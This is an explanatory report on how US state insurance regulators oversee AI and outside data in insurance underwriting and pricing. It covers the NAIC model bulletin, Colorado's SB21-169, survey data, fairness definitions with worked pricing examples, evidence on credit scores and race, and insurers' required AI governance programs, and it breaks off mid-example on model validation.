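# How US State Insurance Regulators Write and Enforce Rules for AI in Underwriting and Pricing

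## How states regulate insurance and how insurers use AI

Each US state regulates the insurance sold within its borders because federal law leaves most insurance regulation to the states. A state insurance department licenses insurers, checks that they can pay their claims, reviews many of their prices and examines how they treat customers. Since 2020, several departments have also issued guidance or binding rules on insurers' use of artificial intelligence (AI) and of data from outside the traditional application in underwriting and pricing. Underwriting means deciding whether to insure an applicant and in which risk class, and pricing, or rating, means setting the premium.

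### From risk class to premium

In an average year, six of every hundred cars covered by a hypothetical auto insurer have a claim, and the average claim costs $10,000, so the expected loss per car is 0.06 × $10,000 = $600. The insurer plans to spend 75 cents of each premium dollar on claims, with the rest going to staff, agents, taxes and profit. Its base premium is therefore $600 ÷ 0.75 = $800.

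When a 22-year-old applies for car insurance, the insurer finds one speeding ticket and no accidents on her driving record and accepts her in its standard class. It would have put her in the preferred class if her record were spotless, and refused her if she had two convictions for drunk driving. The insurer then calculates her price from a base of $800 a year. Past claims show that drivers under 25 cost 1.6 times the base, cars kept in her district 1.1 times, and her model of car 0.9 times. The standard class has a factor of 1, so she pays $800 × 1.6 × 1.1 × 0.9, or about $1,267 a year. In the preferred class, which has a factor of 0.85, she would pay about $1,077.

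For auto and home insurance, the traditional rule in state law is that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A rate is excessive if it brings in far more than the insurer needs to cover claims, expenses and a reasonable profit. It is inadequate if it brings in too little to pay claims, which eventually hurts policyholders too. Unfair discrimination, in the traditional actuarial sense, means charging different prices to people whose expected costs are the same. Under that definition, the factor of 1.6 for young drivers is lawful as long as the claims data support it. States disagree about whether a factor that predicts claims accurately can still be unfair because it burdens one racial group more than others.

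States mostly do not subject life insurers to this kind of rate review, though statutes forbid them to discriminate between people of the same class and life expectancy. In health insurance for individuals and small employers, federal law lets premiums vary only with age, area, tobacco use and family size.

### Who writes the rules, and what force they have

A commissioner, called a director or superintendent in some states, heads each state's insurance department. Voters elect the commissioner in eleven states, including California. In most other states, the governor appoints the commissioner.

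A commissioner's power to enforce a requirement depends on the type of document that contains it. A statute is an act of the legislature and binds insurers directly. A regulation, which the commissioner issues, also binds insurers, but only within the powers that a statute grants, and usually after public notice and a comment period. In a bulletin, the commissioner explains how the department interprets existing law and what its examiners will expect to see. Ignoring a bulletin does not in itself break the law, so to penalize an insurer the department has to show a breach of the underlying statute or regulation. New York's circular letters work the same way. Still, few insurers would treat such a document as optional, since the department that wrote it also conducts the examinations.

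Much of the wording of state insurance rules starts at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern the NAIC and use it to set standards, review one another's work and coordinate oversight (NAIC, 2025). The NAIC cannot bind a state, so when it wants a uniform statute, it drafts a model law that each legislature can choose to pass.

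The NAIC addressed AI through a model bulletin in December 2023, which a commissioner can issue without going to the legislature. Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's commissioner, reminded colleagues that it was "an interpretive bulletin" for each state to consider, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. A reference list from the NAIC (2026) shows that 24 states and the District of Columbia had issued it by May 1, 2026. Pennsylvania called it a "notice", Virginia an "administrative letter", Washington a "technical assistance advisory" and Hawaii a "memorandum". Colorado has not issued the bulletin and regulates external consumer data under a 2021 statute.

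The bulletin's forerunner was a set of AI principles that NAIC members adopted in August 2020, drawing on those of the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy democracies, as InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulators grapple with how and whether to regulate AI* reported. The principles cover fairness and ethics, accountability, compliance with the law, transparency, and the security and robustness of systems. Under them, insurers should take proactive steps against proxy discrimination, the use of a permitted variable that works wholly or partly because it stands in for a protected trait such as race. Insurers should also monitor their systems and repair unintended harm, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides*.

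The NAIC's principles are not binding, but insurers know them. In the NAIC's 2025 health survey, nearly 92% of companies reported having governance principles modeled on the NAIC's. Companies have good reason to say yes when their own regulator asks, so the figure is better evidence that they know the principles than that they follow them.

### The models, and what outside data adds

Factors like the 1.6 for young drivers typically come from a generalized linear model (GLM), a statistical method that insurers have used for decades. An analyst chooses the variables, and the fitting procedure finds the weight for each that best matches past claims. In its usual form for pricing:

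ln(expected cost) = b₀ + b₁ × (under 25) + b₂ × (district) + b₃ × (car model)

Each variable is 1 if the description fits the driver and 0 if it does not. Adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers, so each weight converts into a factor. For example, a weight of 0.47 for drivers under 25 gives a factor of e^0.47, or about 1.6. An examiner can read such a model line by line and ask for the evidence behind any factor.

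Newer machine-learning methods are harder to interpret than GLMs. One common type, the ensemble, may combine hundreds of small decision trees, each of which splits drivers into groups using the questions that best separate those with high claim costs from those with low ones. An ensemble can detect that youth matters much more when the driver has a powerful car, a pattern that an analyst using a GLM would have to think of and add by hand. Its predictions are often better than a GLM's, but no single number in the model shows how much being 22 affects the price.

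The line between statistics and AI is partly a matter of definition, and regulators have moved it. The NAIC is drafting a questionnaire for examiners, the Evaluation Tool, which it now also calls the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The August 2026 draft, in the papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), treats GLMs as a machine-learning technique and warns that they too can discriminate unfairly. It asks insurers to count GLMs, generative or agentic models, and all other machine learning separately, which should make the answers easier to interpret than those from the NAIC's earlier surveys.

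Life insurers barely used deep learning, the technology behind chatbots, in underwriting and pricing when regulators surveyed them in 2023. The NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* lists ensembles, regression and regularization (a way to stop a model from fitting noise) as the main techniques, and counts no neural networks among the models that help set pricing assumptions. Of 48 models that assigned risk classes, 29 ran with no human intervention, compared with only 5 of 47 models for pricing assumptions. This difference is roughly what one would expect, since an actuary sets a pricing assumption for a whole product, while every applicant needs a risk class.

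External consumer data is data from outside the traditional application. Colorado's regulation for life insurers, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026), covers sources that "supplement or supplant traditional underwriting factors". The NAIC asked life insurers about types including credit-based insurance scores, public records, biometrics, online media and telematics (sensor or phone data on how a person drives).

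Suppose the invented insurer adds a credit-based score and, based on past claims, charges people with the 22-year-old's score 15% more. Her premium rises from $1,267 to $1,457, though her driving has not changed. A telematics app that records gentle braking might lower it again. Life insurers often use outside records to save time, because the records can replace a medical exam. But an applicant may never have seen the record that raised her price, and so cannot spot an error in it. A score that reflects finances or neighborhood may also be correlated with race.

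### What insurers told the NAIC

Groups of states surveyed insurers about AI four times between 2021 and 2025. They used their market conduct authority, the legal power to inspect how an insurer treats customers. In the life and health surveys, at least, the states agreed not to use the answers to judge any company's compliance. The percentages below are shares of all insurers that answered.

| Line | Survey year | States | Insurers | Using, planning or exploring AI | In underwriting | In rating or pricing |
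|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 2021 | 9 | 193 | 169 (88%) | 59 (31%) | 77 (40%) |
| Homeowners | 2023 | 10 | 194 | 136 (70%) | 120 (62%) | 89 (46%) |
| Life | 2023 | 14 | 161 | 94 (58%) | 33 (20%), to set risk classes | 27 (17%), to set pricing assumptions |
| Health | 2025 | 16 | 93 | 86 (92%) | No such category | 59 (63%), including plan design |

The auto and homeowners rows come from Cole and colleagues, whose life figures are much higher, at 75% for underwriting and 40% for pricing. Those life figures cannot be right, because they imply that 121 life insurers had AI in underwriting, when only 94 reported using, planning to use or exploring AI. The error comes from a table in the NAIC life report on how long companies had used AI. Two of its columns are identical, so adding across a row counts many companies twice. In every row, the repeated figure and the "not applicable" count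 add up to 76, the number of current users. The most likely reading is that 54 life insurers had AI in underwriting and 29 in pricing.

All the table's percentages combine current use with plans and experiments. Among life insurers, 76 of 161 (47%) were already using AI. Among health insurers, 78 of 93 (84%) were. The NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* gives the 84% figure in its summary, and other writers often compare it with the 88% for auto as if the two measured the same thing. For auto insurers, Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Fall 2022 National Meeting Highlights* (2022) reported that 70% of companies used AI in claims and 2% in loss prevention, compared with 80% and 8% when plans are included.

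The gap is widest in health pricing. Of the 59 insurers in that cell of the table, 22 had AI in production. Even those apparently did not use it to set prices, since Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys (2025), wrote in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that no company had put an AI model into production to calculate rating factors. Some of the 22 were probably using AI to design plans for particular groups of members, as eight insurers in the individual market reported doing.

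The surveys also defined machine learning differently. As Humphreys points out, the life and health surveys counted GLMs, while the auto and homeowners surveys did not. Including GLMs raises the life and health figures by an unknown amount, though the effect in health may be modest, since most companies said that GLMs affected less than a quarter of their business. The 40% figure for auto rating leaves out GLMs, which insurers use for much of their routine auto pricing, so it understates how much they use statistical models to set premiums.

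The samples lean toward large companies. Auto insurers had to write more than $75 million in premiums to be included, and health insurers generally more than $250 million. Seven states took part in all four surveys (Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Louisiana, North Dakota, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin). The four most populous states took part in none, though many of the sampled insurers also sell there.

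The older surveys are now out of date, and the auto survey's answers predate ChatGPT. Humphreys acknowledged that the years between surveys affect any comparison, as InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* reported. There seems to be no newer count, since the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, last updated in April 2026, lists nothing after the health survey.

The available evidence is testimony, and the accounts differ. Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer who co-leads an AI team at the firm Faegre Drinker, said in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot* that insurers are using AI for underwriting and pricing. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC working group in August 2026 that companies typically say they do not use AI for underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. Imsirovic said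 those that do use it usually use it to turn unstructured documents into structured data. The two accounts may be compatible, because an insurer that has run a GLM or a tree ensemble for years may not think of it as AI when a rating agency asks.

### Main rules and guidance, 2020 to December 2026

Most of the dates for individual states come from the NAIC reference list.

- **August 2020:** NAIC members adopt the principles on AI.
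- **September 30, 2020:** Texas issues a bulletin on insurers' use of third-party data.
- **2021:** Colorado enacts its statute on external consumer data.
- **June 30, 2022:** California issues a bulletin on racial bias in marketing, rating, underwriting and claims.
- **November 2023:** Colorado's governance regulation for life insurers takes effect.
- **December 4, 2023:** The NAIC adopts the model bulletin.
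- **February 1, 2024:** Alaska becomes the first state to issue the model bulletin.
- **July 11, 2024:** New York issues its circular letter on AI and external consumer data in underwriting and pricing.
- **October 15, 2025:** Colorado extends its governance regulation to auto and health insurers.
- **December 10, 2025:** Hawaii becomes the 24th state to issue the model bulletin.
- **March 2026:** Twelve states begin to pilot the NAIC's Evaluation Tool.
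- **August 31, 2026:** An NAIC working group takes up a fifth draft of the tool and plans a vote at the Fall National Meeting.
- **November 2026:** California finalizes a solvency rule that makes insurers assess AI among the risks to their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026).

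## What counts as unfair discrimination when a model never sees race

Insurers generally do not record their customers' race, so their pricing models cannot include it. A model can still produce higher prices for one racial group than another, because address, credit history and many other variables correlate with race. Whether that difference is unfair discrimination depends on which of four standards the law applies.

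### Four standards for one price

Suppose an insurer charges more for home insurance in a part of a city where most residents are Black. Under the traditional standard, actuarial fairness, customers with equal expected costs should pay equal prices. The higher price is fair by this standard if claims from that area cost more, whatever the reason.

A ban on protected inputs forbids the insurer to use race itself. This insurer already complies, since it never knew anyone's race. Some laws also ban the most obvious substitutes. For example, the federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act defines genetic information to include family medical history as well as test results, as *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) explains.

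Under a ban on proxies, the surcharge is proxy discrimination if the area predicts claims only because it separates Black residents from white ones, but not if it predicts claims because the houses there have old pipes that burst. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) treat proxy discrimination as a subset of disparate impact in which a neutral practice harms a protected class and is useful to the firm at least partly because it has that effect. The firm need not intend the discrimination or even know about it.

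Disparate impact is the broadest standard because it starts from the result. Black residents pay more on average, so the insurer has to justify the surcharge, whether the cause is pipes or race. In employment law, a firm can justify a disparity by showing business necessity, unless a less discriminatory practice would achieve the same goal.

A variable can be a proxy for one trait and not for another. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which predict certain cancers. Membership would probably still predict claims if the model included race, but probably not if it included each applicant's genetic risk. Membership is therefore a proxy for genes, and the harm to Black applicants would be disparate impact but not proxy discrimination by race.

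State insurance law did not impose liability for disparate impact when Prince and Schwarcz wrote. They criticized a 2019 NAIC draft on reviewing predictive models, which told regulators to look for "unfairly discriminatory" data without further explanation. They read this standard as requiring only an actuarial relationship between the data and projected claims.

### Colorado's definition, element by element

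The Colorado General Assembly changed the state's law a year later with *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021), or SB21-169, which prohibits unfair discrimination based on race, color, ethnic or national origin, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, or gender expression. The list does not include age or income.

Under the act, unfair discrimination includes using external consumer data, or a model built on it, when three conditions are met. The data or model correlates with a protected class, its use results in a "disproportionately negative outcome" for that class, and that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and underwriting costs.

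Correlation with race is easy to show. The act sets no minimum strength for the correlation, and probably few, if any, of its examples of external data are wholly unrelated to race. These examples include credit scores, locations, purchasing habits, home ownership, education, occupation and court records.

Showing that an outcome is disproportionately negative requires comparing results between groups. The act does not specify which results to compare, such as refusals or prices, or how large a difference is disproportionate. It leaves the commissioner to write rules for each type of insurance on how insurers can show that they have tested for unfair discrimination.

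The last element reintroduces actuarial fairness. If a credit score raises Black applicants' premiums by 10%, and their claims are also 10% higher, the insurer can argue that the outcome does not exceed the correlation with losses. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on the meaning of "reasonable", which the act does not define.

The act does not apply to title insurance, surety bonds or most commercial insurance, but it does cover business owners' and general liability policies with annual premiums of $10,000 or less. Life, annuity, disability and long-term care insurers may still use a person's medical, family, occupational, disability and behavioral information if it has a direct, actuarially sound relationship to mortality, morbidity or longevity. They do not have to test that information, and no insurer has to test long-standing underwriting practices. These testing exemptions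 end when the information is included in tests of a model that also uses external data.

SB21-169 applies "in addition to" Colorado's older ban on unfair discrimination. Under the traditional approach of actuarial fairness, regulators compare people with the same expected cost, while the act's definition starts from a comparison of protected classes and applies regardless of intent. The act covers marketing and claims management as well as underwriting and pricing, and it requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination themselves. If they find an unfairly discriminatory impact, the rules must give them a reasonable time to remedy it. The act does not require insurers to ask customers for their race, however, which makes the impact harder to find.

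### Why deleting race does not remove its influence

*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) works out the mathematics of the problem by comparing three prices for the same policy. Let Y be the cost of a person's claims, X the variables the insurer may use, and D the protected trait.

The best-estimate price uses everything:

μ(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d]

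A prediction that uses the protected trait is the most accurate available, but it discriminates directly, because two people who differ only in that trait can pay different prices.

The unaware price leaves the trait out. It is the average cost of everyone with the same permitted variables, E[Y | X = x], which is equal to:

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x), summed over all groups d

The term P(d | x) is the probability that someone with these permitted variables, x, belongs to group d. The insurer never calculates it, but it still affects the price because the average claim in an area depends on who lives there.

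The discrimination-free price replaces that probability with a fixed set of weights:

h*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d), summed over all groups d

The weights P*(d) do not depend on x, so everyone's price reflects the same mix of groups. The simplest weights are each group's share of the insurer's customers.

Suppose the expected cost is 100 for a member of group A and 200 for a member of group B, wherever they live. The insurer knows which of two equally populated areas each customer lives in, but not their group. Half of all customers belong to each group.

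| | Share in group A | Share in group B | Unaware price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 |
| Area 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 180 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 |

In this example, area has no effect on anyone's cost, but the unaware model charges 60 more in area 2 solely because the mix of groups differs between areas. Under that model, members of group A pay 132 on average and members of group B pay 168. Under the discrimination-free price, everyone pays 150.

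Now suppose bad roads in area 2 add 50 to every resident's cost. The unaware prices become 120 and 230, and the discrimination-free prices 150 and 200. Of the 110 gap between the unaware prices, the formula keeps the 50 caused by the roads and removes the other 60. Group B still pays more on average, 190 against group A's 160, because more of its members live near the bad roads. That remaining difference is disparate impact without proxy discrimination. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) also treats proxy discrimination and demographic disparities as separate problems.

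SB21-169 is also ambiguous when applied to these numbers. Its list of external data includes "locations", area is correlated with group, and group B pays more. But in the example without bad roads, the unaware price of 180 equals the average cost of insuring a resident of area 2. An insurer could say that the outcome matches losses and so does not exceed a reasonable correlation with them. A regulator could reply that a correlation with losses is not reasonable when it arises entirely from group membership. The text supports either reading, but the act bans pure proxies only under the regulator's.

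Removing a protected trait from a model is sometimes enough to prevent proxy discrimination. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) points out that proxy discrimination occurs only when the trait affects expected cost and the permitted variables also carry information about the trait. If race adds nothing to the prediction once the permitted variables are known, the unaware price, which is calculated without race, is the same as the discrimination-free price.

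### What the formula costs

Lindholm and colleagues also give a health insurance example with illustrative claim counts, in which sex is the protected trait. Women make up 85% of the smokers but only 30% of the non-smokers, and they claim more often than men whether they smoke or not. A model that leaves out sex predicts 0.229 claims per smoker and 0.176 per non-smoker, a difference of about 30%. The discrimination-free formula gives 0.200 and 0.184, a difference of only about 9%, because most of the original gap came from the higher share of women among smokers.

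The new prices would cover only 110.77 claims, but the insurer paid 112. Raising the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3% closes the gap. Insurers are used to making small corrections like this, since they often set relative prices first and the overall level afterwards.

The need for data is a more serious problem. To average over the protected trait, the insurer must first estimate how cost varies with it, which requires knowing the trait for at least some customers. An insurer that has never recorded race can calculate the unaware price but not the discrimination-free one. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses an intermediate case, in which the insurer receives only privacy-protected versions of the trait. US regulators have mostly used estimates of race based on names and addresses.

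The formula can also fail for lack of examples. If a permitted variable is attendance at a girls' college, there are no male graduates from whom to estimate a man's cost. The method is symmetrical, so it protects whichever group costs more to insure, regardless of who has suffered discrimination in the past. Its inventors do not recommend it for all circumstances or claim that it matches any country's legal definition of discrimination.

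### Definitions that disagree

Computer scientists usually define fairness by comparing groups. Of these definitions, actuaries most often borrow demographic parity, which requires prices to have the same distribution in every group. The prices in the bad-roads example fail that test even after the formula removes all proxy discrimination. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), from the same research group, gives a similar example in which a price free of proxy discrimination fails all three of the most popular group criteria. Equalizing average prices across groups therefore requires a different law from banning proxies.

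Newer papers add further candidates. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a price that responds as little as possible to the protected trait. In its example with men and women, both this price and the discrimination-free one mostly lie between the two groups' best-estimate prices. But the new price penalizes risky behavior more, and for the riskiest customers it exceeds even the price for men, the costlier group. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) calls for premiums to match average claims within groups as well as overall, which is closer to actuarial fairness. This approach works only for sensitive features that the insurer's data contain or imply, so it helps little with unrecorded race.

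*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a practical check for proxies. The analyst estimates how much a variable such as credit score affects the price, then adds race to the model and estimates the effect again. If the effect shrinks, the variable was partly standing in for race. The check requires race data, but only for testing, not for setting prices.

### Why more powerful models make proxies more likely

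A human underwriter could stop using ZIP codes to avoid proxies. Prince and Schwarcz argue that this does not work for AI, because a model trained to predict claims will find substitutes for any predictive information it lacks, including combinations of variables that no person would recognize. Without genetic test results, for instance, it might use television viewing, spending and location data.

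The strength of the argument depends on why the protected trait predicts claims. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the illness, and no other information can replace it. A model without genetic data will therefore keep using whatever is associated with the gene, such as visits to a support group's website. Sex predicts car accidents partly through how carefully people drive, which insurers have found hard to measure. Proxy discrimination in car insurance could therefore fade as telematics data on sudden braking become common. Sex also predicts life expectancy partly through habits such as smoking, and a model with data on smoking does not need sex as a proxy for it.

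Prince and Schwarcz call these cases causal, opaque and indirect. Race probably fits mostly in the last two. If Black drivers have more claims because of road conditions or income, better data on roads and income would reduce a model's use of race proxies, though perhaps not the price difference. So the prediction that proxy discrimination will inevitably grow is more convincing for genes than for race.

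They also doubt that ordinary disparate impact liability can solve the problem. By definition, a proxy helps predict claims, so a firm can nearly always show a business necessity for using it. SB21-169 has the same weakness if "reasonable correlation" covers any statistical link with losses.

The surest of the remedies they discuss is to let insurers use only approved variables. California's Proposition 103 does this for auto insurance by basing premiums on driving record, mileage, years of experience and other factors that the commissioner adopts. The Affordable Care Act does the same for health insurance, but some insurers have responded by designing benefits or marketing to deter costly customers. Another remedy is to collect data on protected traits and share it with regulators. Legislators could also require more transparency, a plausible causal connection between each variable and the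 risk, or models that remove proxy effects mathematically, as the discrimination-free price does.

### Credit scores and race

Credit-based insurance scores are the best-studied case. Insurers use them to predict claims, not whether a customer will pay the premium. In a 2003 law, Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study them, and both sides of the debate still cite the resulting study, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007).

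The FTC used auto policy data to predict claims, first without credit scores and then with them. Adding scores raised the average predicted cost by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and lowered it by 1.6% for non-Hispanic whites and 4.9% for Asians. When the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighborhood income to the model, the increases fell only slightly, to 8.9% for African Americans and 3.5% for Hispanics. The FTC attributed these drops of 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points to scores acting as a proxy for the added variables.

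By this measure, about a ninth of the effect on African Americans was proxy discrimination and the rest was disparate impact. Scores also predicted claims within each minority group, so they were not purely a proxy for race. The FTC tried and failed to build a score that predicted risk equally well with smaller racial differences. It also could not establish why credit history predicts accidents.

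The FTC's data covered 2000 and 2001 and came from five insurers with 27% of the market, according to insideARM's *Minorities Have Lower Credit Scores*. One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she distrusted the integrity of the data. In a statement from the Consumer Federation of America (2007), an advocacy group, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center said the FTC had played down its own findings on race.

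The Washington, D.C., Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking studied auto premiums from 2019 to 2021 in its *Report on Market Conduct Examination*. It estimated each driver's race and found that Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 a year and white drivers $705. After the department accounted for age, driving record, coverage limits and several other factors, $271 of the $326 gap remained.

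The same study found that Black drivers' losses were 2.38 times those of white drivers. Insurers paid out 60 cents in claims for each premium dollar from Black drivers, compared with 36 cents for white drivers. Black drivers therefore paid less than white drivers relative to their group's losses, but more than white drivers with similar records and policies. The regulator suspected that credit scores and homeownership discounts contributed to this difference, but it had no data on either. It also lacked the value of each car and a full history of earlier claims, so the $271 is an unexplained difference, not an estimate of bias.

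The best recent evidence on home insurance covers credit and price but not race. In *Pricing Protection*, Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 70 million policies linked to mortgages. In 2024, homeowners in the lowest fifth of credit scores paid about $550 a year more than those in the highest fifth for the same coverage, a difference of about 24% of the average premium. Location and disaster risk did not explain the difference.

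The Consumer Federation of America's *Penalized* (2025) gives a much larger increase for a typical homeowner with a low score, $1,996 or 99%. Robert Passmore of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association called the method in *Penalized* flawed because final premiums often differ from quotes, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Having a low credit score can double your homeowners insurance cost*. Quotes can isolate the effect of a score by holding everything else constant. Actual premiums also reflect which insurer people choose, so the 24% figure is the better guide to what mortgage holders pay.

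*Penalized* says that credit-based pricing disproportionately harms Black, Hispanic and Native American homeowners, whose scores tend to be lower. The report calls this "proxy discrimination", according to PropertyCasualty360's *States most impacted by credit-driven insurance pricing* (2025), but in Prince and Schwarcz's terms it is evidence of disparate impact. Showing a proxy effect would require checking, as the FTC did, whether scores lose predictive power once race is in the model.

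Location, as well as credit, may link race to price. The Consumer Federation of America's *Redlined* (2026) finds higher home premiums in Black and Hispanic neighborhoods even after accounting for important risk factors. Its 216,151 test quotes were all for a homeowner with an average credit score and a 20-year-old house with a $350,000 replacement value, according to Real Estate News (2026). Individual credit therefore cannot explain the gap, though location could. The group says this raises the possibility of racial bias through geographical proxies, but the evidence does not establish that such bias occurred.

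A motor insurance portfolio provides some direct evidence of a proxy effect. Lindholm's group found that standard pricing models would charge young members of one ethnic minority more than they would if ethnicity had no influence on prices, according to Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing*.

### Who pays when a factor goes

Insurers argue that a factor that predicts claims belongs in the price, even if it correlates with race. They say that if regulators remove it, lower-risk customers pay more to cover the cost. David Snyder of the American Insurance Association said in PropertyCasualty360's *FTC sees credit scoring as valid tool* (2007) that credit scores "reduce subsidization of bad risks by good ones", so most people pay less. Insurers also cite the FTC's finding that scores would lower premiums for 59% of consumers and raise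 them for 41%, as the newsletter Briefs reported.

The discrimination-free price has the same effect. In the two-area example, it raises the price in area 1 from 120 to 150, although the average resident there still costs the insurer 120. A competitor free to charge 125 would attract those residents and leave the first insurer with area 2, where it collects 150 for people who cost 180. One insurer could not sustain such prices alone, so the rule would have to apply to every insurer.

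Washington State tested the cost-shifting argument when it banned credit-based pricing in 2021. A court overturned the ban about a year later. Costs did shift, as insurers had predicted. Blonz and colleagues found that under the ban, homeowners with low credit scores paid about $175 a year less and those with high scores paid about $100 more. The ban removed about 70% of the relationship between credit and premiums, but that relationship returned soon after the ban ended. The researchers found no effect on how much coverage people bought or on mortgage delinquency. However, the ban was short and mortgage lenders usually require insurance, so this is weak evidence of what people would do over a longer period or without a mortgage.

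Consumer advocates accept some of that shift as the purpose of the rule. They argue that careful people should not pay more because of their finances, particularly for insurance the law requires. The Consumer Federation of America's *Comments on Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Auto Insurance Report* (2024) puts the average annual premium for drivers with perfect records at $470 with excellent credit and $1,012 with poor credit. *Price signals and credit penalties in the home insurance market* argues that if credit does not cause hurricane damage, charging more for poor credit gives nobody a reason to strengthen a roof. California, Massachusetts and Maryland already ban the use of credit information in home insurance pricing.

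The advocates' case is stronger if credit scores measure wealth rather than how careful people are. Blonz and colleagues found some evidence of this. Claim rates were higher in areas with lower credit scores, and insurers charged people with low scores more for the same predicted disaster damage. One plausible reason is that people without savings file claims for losses that others would pay for themselves. These claims cost the insurer money, so the surcharge is actuarially fair, but it also charges people for having no savings.

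Insurers offer a different explanation for cars. Robert Gordon of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told Congress in 2023 that studies link credit scores directly to hard braking and acceleration. The D.C. Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking replied that it would accept hard braking itself as a factor, because its link to accidents is obvious. The department said an insurer that uses credit as a substitute for braking should have to pass a "balancing test", showing that the score's value in predicting losses outweighs its role as a proxy for race. The department had not designed such a test when it published the study.

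## The written AI program insurers must keep

An insurer must show which models it runs, what data they use and who approved them before a regulator can judge whether a model's prices are unfairly discriminatory. Regulators in 24 states and the District of Columbia have issued the NAIC's model bulletin, under which they expect insurers to keep a written AI program, but an insurer does not break the law merely by lacking one. Colorado requires a similar program by regulation, along with an annual report that a company officer must sign.

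### The law behind the bulletin

The NAIC (2023) based the model bulletin on five of its older model laws, and each state fills in the citations to its own versions. One model law prohibits unfair trade practices, and another sets standards for handling claims. The rating law for property and casualty insurance, which includes auto and home policies, prohibits excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory rates. A governance law requires insurers to report on how they run the company, and a market conduct law lets state insurance departments investigate how insurers treat customers.

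The rating law applies "regardless of the methodology that the Insurer used", so a price that would be illegal if an actuary calculated it by hand is also illegal if a neural network does. But the bulletin cannot forbid a price that existing statutes allow, because it only interprets those statutes. In a state that judges unfair discrimination by expected cost alone, an insurer may still use a variable that predicts claims only because it stands in for race, whether or not the insurer has an AI program.

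The bulletin's definition of an "adverse consumer outcome" has the same limit. It covers only decisions that harm a consumer "in a manner that violates those standards", meaning the insurance standards that the department enforces. At a minimum, those standards forbid decisions that are inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory. A $500 surcharge is therefore not an adverse consumer outcome if claims data support it, but a $20 surcharge may be one if it results from someone else's accident record.

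The AI program is meant to reduce the risk of adverse consumer outcomes by preventing violations of insurance law. An insurer can run it perfectly and still charge one racial group much more than another.

### What goes into the program

The bulletin defines an AI system as any machine-based system that generates predictions, recommendations, content or other output that influences decisions. It defines a predictive model as one that mines historic data to find patterns and predict outcomes, which seems broad enough to include generalized linear models (GLMs). The program should cover every stage of the insurance business, from product design and marketing to claims and fraud detection, and every stage of a system's life, from design to retirement.

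How strict the controls should be depends on the insurer's own assessment of the risk to consumers. The NAIC lists five considerations:

- the nature of the decision
- the type and degree of potential harm
- how far humans take part in the final decision
- how well the affected consumer can understand the outcome
- how much the insurer relies on data and models from other companies

A model that rejects applicants without human review would need much stricter controls than one that sorts incoming mail. Matching controls to risk spares a small insurer with one simple model from building a large compliance department. It also lets insurers decide whether they need stricter controls, even though they would have to pay for them. An examiner can ask an insurer to explain its decision, but this may happen years after the model went into use, or never.

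Responsibility for the program should lie with senior managers who answer to the board of directors or one of its committees. Below them, the NAIC suggests that insurers consider committees that include actuaries, data scientists, underwriters, claims staff, compliance officers and lawyers. It also suggests clear chains of command, training, and independence between the people who make decisions at successive stages. Independence matters because people who built a model may be reluctant to recommend abandoning it.

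The risk controls begin with data lineage, the record of where data came from and how it was processed before reaching the model. For a driving score, the record might start with a phone's motion sensor, continue with the software that records sudden deceleration as "hard braking", and end with the number of such events per thousand miles. If someone later changes the definition of hard braking, the insurer can use the record to identify customers whose scores changed only for that reason. Insurers should also check whether the data is current, accurate and suitable for its purpose.

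Validation tests whether a model works on data other than those used to build it. One method in the bulletin is to compare the model's performance on unseen data during development with its performance after launch. Suppose an auto insurer sets aside some past policies while building a pricing model. The model predicts 900 claims on those policies, and customers actually made 918, 2% more. In the first year after launch, it again predicts 900 claims, but customers make 1,035, 15% more.

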